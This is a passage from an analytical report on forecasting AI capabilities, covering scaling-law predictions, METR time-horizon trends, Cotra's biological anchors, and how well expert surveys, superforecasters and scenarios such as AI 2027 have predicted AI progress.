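They tested this on a series of models that differed mainly in size. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and 12 points too low even when the law was fitted to models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In its worst failure, the standard law forecast a score of nearly 100 per cent on a mathematics contest for a model that scored 12 per cent.

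The random starts affected these forecasts too. Forecasts for the main series missed by 10.2 points on average when they used a single training run at each size. Averaging three runs at each of the smaller sizes reduced the average error to 3.3 points.

For a company that quadruples its compute every year, a thousandfold lead in compute would give about five years' warning. No developer keeps the same data and methods for that long, so nobody should expect that much warning in practice. The large models also already existed, and leading models can solve much harder problems than those in GSM8K. Still, the result weakens the case that an ability is unpredictable just because small models score zero.

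### Watching for a precursor during training

A developer who can't forecast an ability before training might still get a warning before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. Before a network can do this, one of its parts normally learns to look back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny networks, identical except for their random starts, on an artificial language and set an alarm to go off when this looking back passed a fixed level.

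Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps of training, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The fall in prediction error ranked the networks just as well, but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within it in all 15 of the others. He then fixed the rule before testing it further, and it was right in all 10 runs on networks with a different design and in 9 out of 10 on a new language.

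Howe also tested for false alarms, which few studies of early warning do. He built networks that could never learn induction, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the alarm did not go off. But in a language where looking back was useful for another purpose, it went off in all ten runs in which induction was impossible, as he had predicted. The false alarms disappeared when he required a slight improvement in the behaviour itself as well as the internal signal.

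The fixed window failed another of his tests. When he halved the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, the gap between the alarm and the ability became 2.3 times as long. He replaced the window with a ratio, so that the ability is expected at about 1.19 times the time of the alarm, and this rule passed a new test on five runs. If an ability would appear on day 30 of training, the alarm would come on about day 25, leaving about five days, which is enough time to pause the training run but not to change a law.

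This single-author preprint covers one simple ability in very small networks, and Howe recorded his predictions in his own files rather than with a third party. The timing also varied so little that a constant forecast of 6,525 steps, chosen in hindsight, would have been wrong by at most 875. He openly reports his failures, including an earlier alarm that seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice in another kind of experiment but failed on fresh runs. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows the precursors of most of the abilities that worry people, and a company training one enormous model has no set of similar runs on which to calibrate an alarm.

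### Unnamed abilities and new methods

Each of these methods requires someone to name the ability first. Ruan and colleagues need weaker models' results on the task, Snell and colleagues need examples for fine-tuning, van Adrichem and colleagues use worked solutions or a stronger model, and Howe needs a known precursor. The 2009 panel could have commissioned a test for voice impersonation because its members had thought of it. Nobody can commission a test for an ability they have not imagined, and Wei and colleagues thought it likely that the full range of tasks language models can do was still unknown. Some abilities that people can name are also awkward to test this way, since fine-tuning a model to design a weapon means collecting weapon-design instructions and training the model on them.

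The fitted relation also holds only while developers keep building models in roughly the same way. Snell and colleagues warn that their curves may not apply to a different architecture, or to models that learn from another model's output. Ruan and colleagues had tested only simple ways of prompting a model, and left using more computing power when a model runs to future work. A few months later, OpenAI's o1 combined new training with much longer reasoning and performed well above the trend for ordinary models.

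Forecasters can track the progress of the new kind of training to some extent once it has begun. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) follows a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters through its later training. Indirect measures of progress agreed well with the model's accuracy on five hard benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This could help a developer predict a model's final performance partway through a training run, but nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict that reasoning models were coming.

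A model's abilities depend partly on what happens after training, which even a perfect formula for training would leave out. Changing only the software around GPT-6 Astra sharply raised its score on ARC-AGI-3. A usable forecast for an untrained model therefore has to specify the software and the amount of computing per question, both of which a developer can change long after training.

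## How far can trends in AI progress be extrapolated?

Scaling laws help predict the next model or two. To look further ahead, forecasters usually draw a line through several years of results and extend it. Ordinary benchmark scores are little use for long-range forecasts because they stop at 100 per cent, and *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out that nobody has yet built the tests that would challenge the systems of 2035. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure without a ceiling, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

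### From a stopwatch to a trend line

The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to training an image classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR times software engineers on each task, typically about four of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each model then tries each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model takes.

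For each model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The constant α reflects how well the model does on very short tasks, and β how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At 50 per cent success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). METR plots these horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and the slope of a straight line fitted to them gives the doubling time.

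The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models. Between those two points, the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

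### One starting point and three forecasts

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks, which put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. With the shortest of these, the horizon one year after Opus 4.5 would be

320 × 2^(365/89) ≈ 5,490 minutes, or about 92 hours.

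The last column of the table shows when each trend reaches 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |

The choice of period changes the forecast horizon nearly fivefold after one year and 22-fold after two. The dates for reaching a given level are much closer together, within about a year and a half. A panel that forecasts when a trend will reach a given level will therefore appear far more certain than one that forecasts the level on a given date, even though both use the same trend lines.

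A trend fitted to a long period draws on more data, but one fitted to a recent period is more likely to reflect current methods. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, but forecasts that the slower rate will return in 2026 or 2027. The faster growth relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could multiply spending on it cheaply while it was a small part of the training budget, but they can't once it takes up a large part.

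### Later readings

In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, the largest reduction equals only about a month of progress.

The noise in individual measurements is a bigger problem. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, compared with about 9 on the fastest of the three trends. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even on the fastest trend, going from 5 to 66 hours would take eleven months. Claude Mythos Preview came next, with an estimate of "at least" 16 hours. METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

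These results favour the faster trends but don't establish the rate, which is better estimated from measurements further inside the test's range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its next major update, whose title includes the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring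 philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it works best when a program can check the answer. If so, the trend on METR's chart mostly shows progress on the work that is easiest to train for, and a panel has little reason to extend it to other kinds of work.

### An uneven scale

Each doubling covers the same distance on METR's chart, but some doublings are much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of every task from the results of 26 models and found that, for AI, 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, in 2023, and early 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore come from the scale itself. This is another reason to prefer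 the 113-day figure, which starts at an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

The doubling time is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in METR's human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but it would change if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

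Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so a chart can't show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that time horizons could go to infinity without other measures of intelligence following. For example, if a model and its successor both succeed at 95 per cent of one-minute tasks, but the successor copes better with longer tasks, β in METR's formula might fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The success rate on eight-hour tasks would then rise from 57 to 76 per cent, while the horizon would rise from 15 hours to 450. If β reached zero, the horizon would be infinite.

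### Will the curve bend?

The early part of an S-shaped curve, before growth slows and levels off, looks much like an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and places the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried such a curve, but had placed the inflection point far in the future.

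Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two fits measure error. Ge and colleagues' curve minimises errors in minutes, whereas METR's trend minimises errors on a logarithmic scale. Estimating one minute for GPT-4 instead of four is an error of only 3 minutes, while a 10% error for a 200-minute model is 20 minutes, even though the GPT-4 error is far larger on a logarithmic scale. The last few models therefore determine Ge and colleagues' curve almost entirely.

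Results from newer models are already hard to fit to the simple S-curve, which reaches half its final height at its inflection point in June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) came out before that date and GPT-5 (214 minutes on the newer tasks) after it, so the curve should level off somewhere between two and seven hours. Opus 4.6's 12 hours might just fit, given that estimate's wide interval, but Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more almost certainly doesn't.

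Ge and colleagues also make a better argument, which treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning added to it. If the first improves tenfold and levels off just as the second begins its own tenfold rise, overall capability grows a hundredfold along what looks like one steady exponential, then stops growing when the second levels off. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then bends towards a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives.

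METR's November results count against a plateau, though they came only a few months after the two forecasts diverged. The exception for breakthroughs also makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can later call the cause of continued growth a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues describe their fit as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue. They also concede that they tested their curves on the data they had fitted them to, and that their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

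The past exponential trend includes the arrival of reasoning models, so extending it assumes that a comparable advance will arrive in time to sustain it.

### Nine minutes at Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising, but denies that they reflect performance on real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's November update, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents complete research tasks inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, he finds a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

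METR-style estimates for the same success rate are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. These estimates come from a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI, not from timed tasks. The higher estimates now in circulation rest on similar reasoning. Benjamin Todd, for example, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

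In 2025 METR wrote that it was unclear how its time horizons corresponded to real-world impact, and that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. Naam acknowledges that METR timed generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. This difference in speed could account for much of the gap, since company researchers are specialists in their own projects.

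A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it equals about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for a rough check. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons in this table come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month.

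| 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon on real work doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. The 80 per cent result is less certain because it extends the curve well below two hours, and its match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck. However, Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's own tasks, where it set a record at 50 per cent but not at 80.

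Naam is therefore probably right about dependable work, though his argument doesn't show that progress on long tasks has stalled. The figure a panel should use depends on how serious a failure would be. A researcher who can quickly check a result and try again gets a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a hospital usually doesn't.

Changes in the task mix could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that would still take a person three hours, so the success rate on three-hour tasks would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

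### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known long-range extrapolation in AI, which predates METR's chart, is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in all areas, would arrive. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based the forecast on trends in computing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews how it has held up.

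Cotra needed two estimates, how much training compute AGI would take and how quickly developers' supply was growing. For the requirement she took a weighted average of five guesses, the "biological anchors" of the forecast's name. One of them was that a system as smart as a person would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. For the supply she used effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently developers use them. If both kinds of growth are steady,

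years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth).

The central date was in the 2050s. It is too early to tell whether that is wrong, but few forecasters would now defend it. According to the blog, most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Much of Cotra's 2020 forecast has proved accurate. She expected progress to come from building enormous computers, which was far from obvious at the time, and she was close on both spending and the falling price of computation. But she badly underestimated gains in efficiency, assuming that better algorithms would make each operation about 30 per cent more useful every year. Epoch AI's later data show the usefulness of each operation tripling every year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain.

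If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute available at the start, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, then AGI would take 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 12 years at the later estimate. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore accounts for much of the forecast's error, but not all of it. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. When Tom Davidson included this speed-up in 2023, the central date moved from 2053 to 2043.

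Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68 per cent a year. She then chose a slower rate because she expected researchers to make faster progress on narrow benchmarks than on general intelligence. Later research found roughly the opposite, that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of her model.

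In 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040, and she now works at METR. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This is not a central forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said more bluntly that it seemed the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". A trend forecast can evidently move by decades in six years even when the method stays the same.

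### Using a trend on a panel

A panel can get a growth rate from a trend and a range of rates by fitting several periods, but the range should be wider than the fits suggest. The analysis Think Fast used data up to April 2026 to forecast time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes and no less than 8, already above the median forecast for 2028.

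Trends also help the panel notice departures, provided it decides beforehand what counts as one. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model with twice the expected horizon is a little over four months early. A single reading as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 can't establish such a lead, so the rule should require several models in a row, preferably from more than one company. When several models depart from the trend, the panel should look for a cause. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, progress could slow again when budgets stop growing so fast.

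We can't predict a new method by extrapolating a trend, as the arrival of reasoning models showed, and we can't use an average trend to predict when a particular ability will arrive. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. To estimate when AI will be able to design useful evaluations, a panel would have to score models on that task repeatedly, because METR's first result, in which no attempt succeeded, isn't enough to establish a trend.

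## How well have experts and forecasters foreseen AI advances?

A panel can use people's judgement as well as trend lines, and enough dated forecasts about AI can now be checked to show how good that judgement is. Forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it, though the size and direction of the error depend on the subject.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is again the Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier. If one forecaster gave an event a 5 per cent chance, another gave it 25 per cent, and it happened, their scores are

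(0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56.

If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.06. For comparison, answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 (Levermore, 2023).

One event proves little about either forecaster. If this one really had a 10 per cent chance, the forecaster who said 5 per cent was the better judge and had bad luck. Over many such events, that forecaster would average a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.093, against 0.113 for the one who said 25 per cent. A fair comparison needs many questions, preferably with separate causes, because a single breakthrough can settle several related questions at once.

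Someone also has to settle the questions beforehand, including what counts as a yes. Levermore graded 32 predictions that AI researchers had made in 2016. Rethink Priorities, the research group where he worked, notes that he later changed his mind about two of them. Those two changes moved the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Those predictions came from AI Impacts' first survey, which 352 researchers answered. For tasks such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, they estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a leading laboratory could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to.

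Overall, the researchers did well. Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, and the researchers' answers had implied about nine. Their score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the researchers' 50 per cent dates with events and counted six milestones that came early and six that came late. He counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, exactly on schedule, although Levermore had judged in February of that year that AI could not yet do it.

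A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who knew only that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks could have scored the same by giving each a 31 per cent chance. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random. But they underestimated progress in text and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics.

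AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the 738 researchers who responded had expected, and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that was 2027. They may have suspected a trick in questions about things that had already happened, but that doesn't explain their answers on the five milestones that ChatGPT passed about three months after the survey. They had placed those four to ten years away.

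Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date researchers gave moved three years later. It would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their 2016 dates. In 2016 that habit happened to produce good dates for moderately hard tasks, so one good set of results is weak evidence that researchers understand what makes a task hard for AI.

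AI Impacts has also asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. The rows up to 2023 are from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the last row is from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

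| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns describe almost the same event, so question wording probably accounts for much of the gap. The date for every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fifteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers at first pushed the date for every occupation back by 28 years. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the revisions suggest that researchers seldom update their forecasts until after a visible success.

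The forecast dates have not always moved in the same direction either. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a repost of a survey from 2012–13, gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts date is back in that range, although the two surveys covered different people.

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Over that period, the leading ECI score rose from 142.7 to 167. According to Portfolio, only about 10 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

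### Contests between experts and superforecasters

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked much sooner. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to forecast scores on benchmarks including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters were professional superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts and not for expertise in AI. Scores rose so quickly that they landed in what Steinhardt, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

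The forecasters knew this when they made their predictions for 2023, but they underestimated progress again, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Sarma and colleagues write that the superforecasters, from the company Hypermind, missed by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did. Because these accounts conflict, the contest is poor evidence about which group to trust.

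A larger tournament allows a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 experts and superforecasters who took part between June and October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then experts debated with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after further debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

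By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last row averages the Brier scores, treating each question as a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
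| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups would have done better by answering 50 per cent each time. On the olympiad, the experts' forecast was almost the same as Christiano's 8 per cent. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four together would have been one in 500 by the experts' figures and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But improvements in language models drove all four, so each group's errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

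Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their advantage on AI may owe as much to optimism about their own technology as to knowledge of it.

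Members of the public who answered the same questions were much less accurate than the experts or the superforecasters, so knowledge did help up to a point. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur, which favors such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and it probably beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

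### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it surveys the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May.

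One question was about the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record when the round opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

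The experts could have seen more of this coming. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months, which is slower than any of the three trends that METR had published for the 50 per cent horizon in January. At the 131-day doubling time, the same starting point would have given almost six hours. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview about two weeks before the round opened, so the panelists, like the researchers of 2022, were partly forecasting something that already existed.

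Superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI reaching 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. They have also revised their forecasts more. Over nine months, their average forecast for AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.39 of a level on a ten-level scale of technologies' importance, compared with 0.20 for the experts. An expert panel that gave superforecasters less weight on AI because of their 2022 results would be correcting for a difference that may no longer exist.

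### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The website AI Digest ran a survey about 2025 that tested whether forecasters had become better at predicting benchmark scores and whether they could predict anything else. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

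| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
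| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24 per cent and AI Digest updated its reference figures some weeks after the survey opened. Still, respondents correctly expected large gains on every test.

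Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. AI Digest had given them a figure from August 2024, which was already too low by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which even from there would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They put the chance at 60 per cent for computer security, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent each time. Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts real help with such weapons.

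Forecasters' underestimates therefore extend beyond benchmarks, but not to every aspect of AI. Forecasters have mainly underestimated what language models can do and how much customers will pay for them, while overestimating progress in robotics and how worried the public would become. Public reaction matters a good deal to a panel concerned with disruption, but a single survey question is very little evidence of how well forecasters can predict it.

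### Forecasts that were too fast

Some people have predicted AI advances far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion until 1997. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people since 1950, including six by Elon Musk. The list leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't be used to work out how often such predictions fail.

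*2025 in AI predictions* lists recent examples. Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematics problems that carry a million-dollar reward. None did. McLau, unlike Musk, gave a numerical probability, so his forecast can be scored. It scores 0.36, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad, since lower scores are better.

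In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario had taken about eighteen months. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. The 65 per cent figure for overall pace comes from averaging by category. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew roughly as expected.

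When events lag behind a scenario, the failure is milder than a missed forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had accepted that adding detail would make the scenario less likely. The authors did become more cautious, moving their expected dates later over the course of 2025.

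Those grades were soon out of date. The scenario predicted that AI would speed up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and early that year its authors marked this prediction as behind schedule. By October, METR's findings implied that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7. The scenario's leading company was predicted to reach $55 billion in yearly revenue in 2026, and Anthropic reportedly passed $65 billion in July. One of the graders had already noted, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when they graded it.

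*AI 2027* still looks much too fast on time horizons. Its model, run at the scenario's speed, put the 80 per cent horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The horizon was measured at 3 hours 6 minutes in May and would have to double about every six weeks to reach that level. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast an 80 per cent horizon of 3.4 hours for the same date, and the actual figure seems likely to fall well between the two forecasts.

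Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely correct, although its author worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so is not a neutral judge. The misses it lists include developments that Kokotajlo expected too late and one that he wrongly expected to happen. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than he had predicted, but the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

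### Long-run beliefs and near-term accuracy

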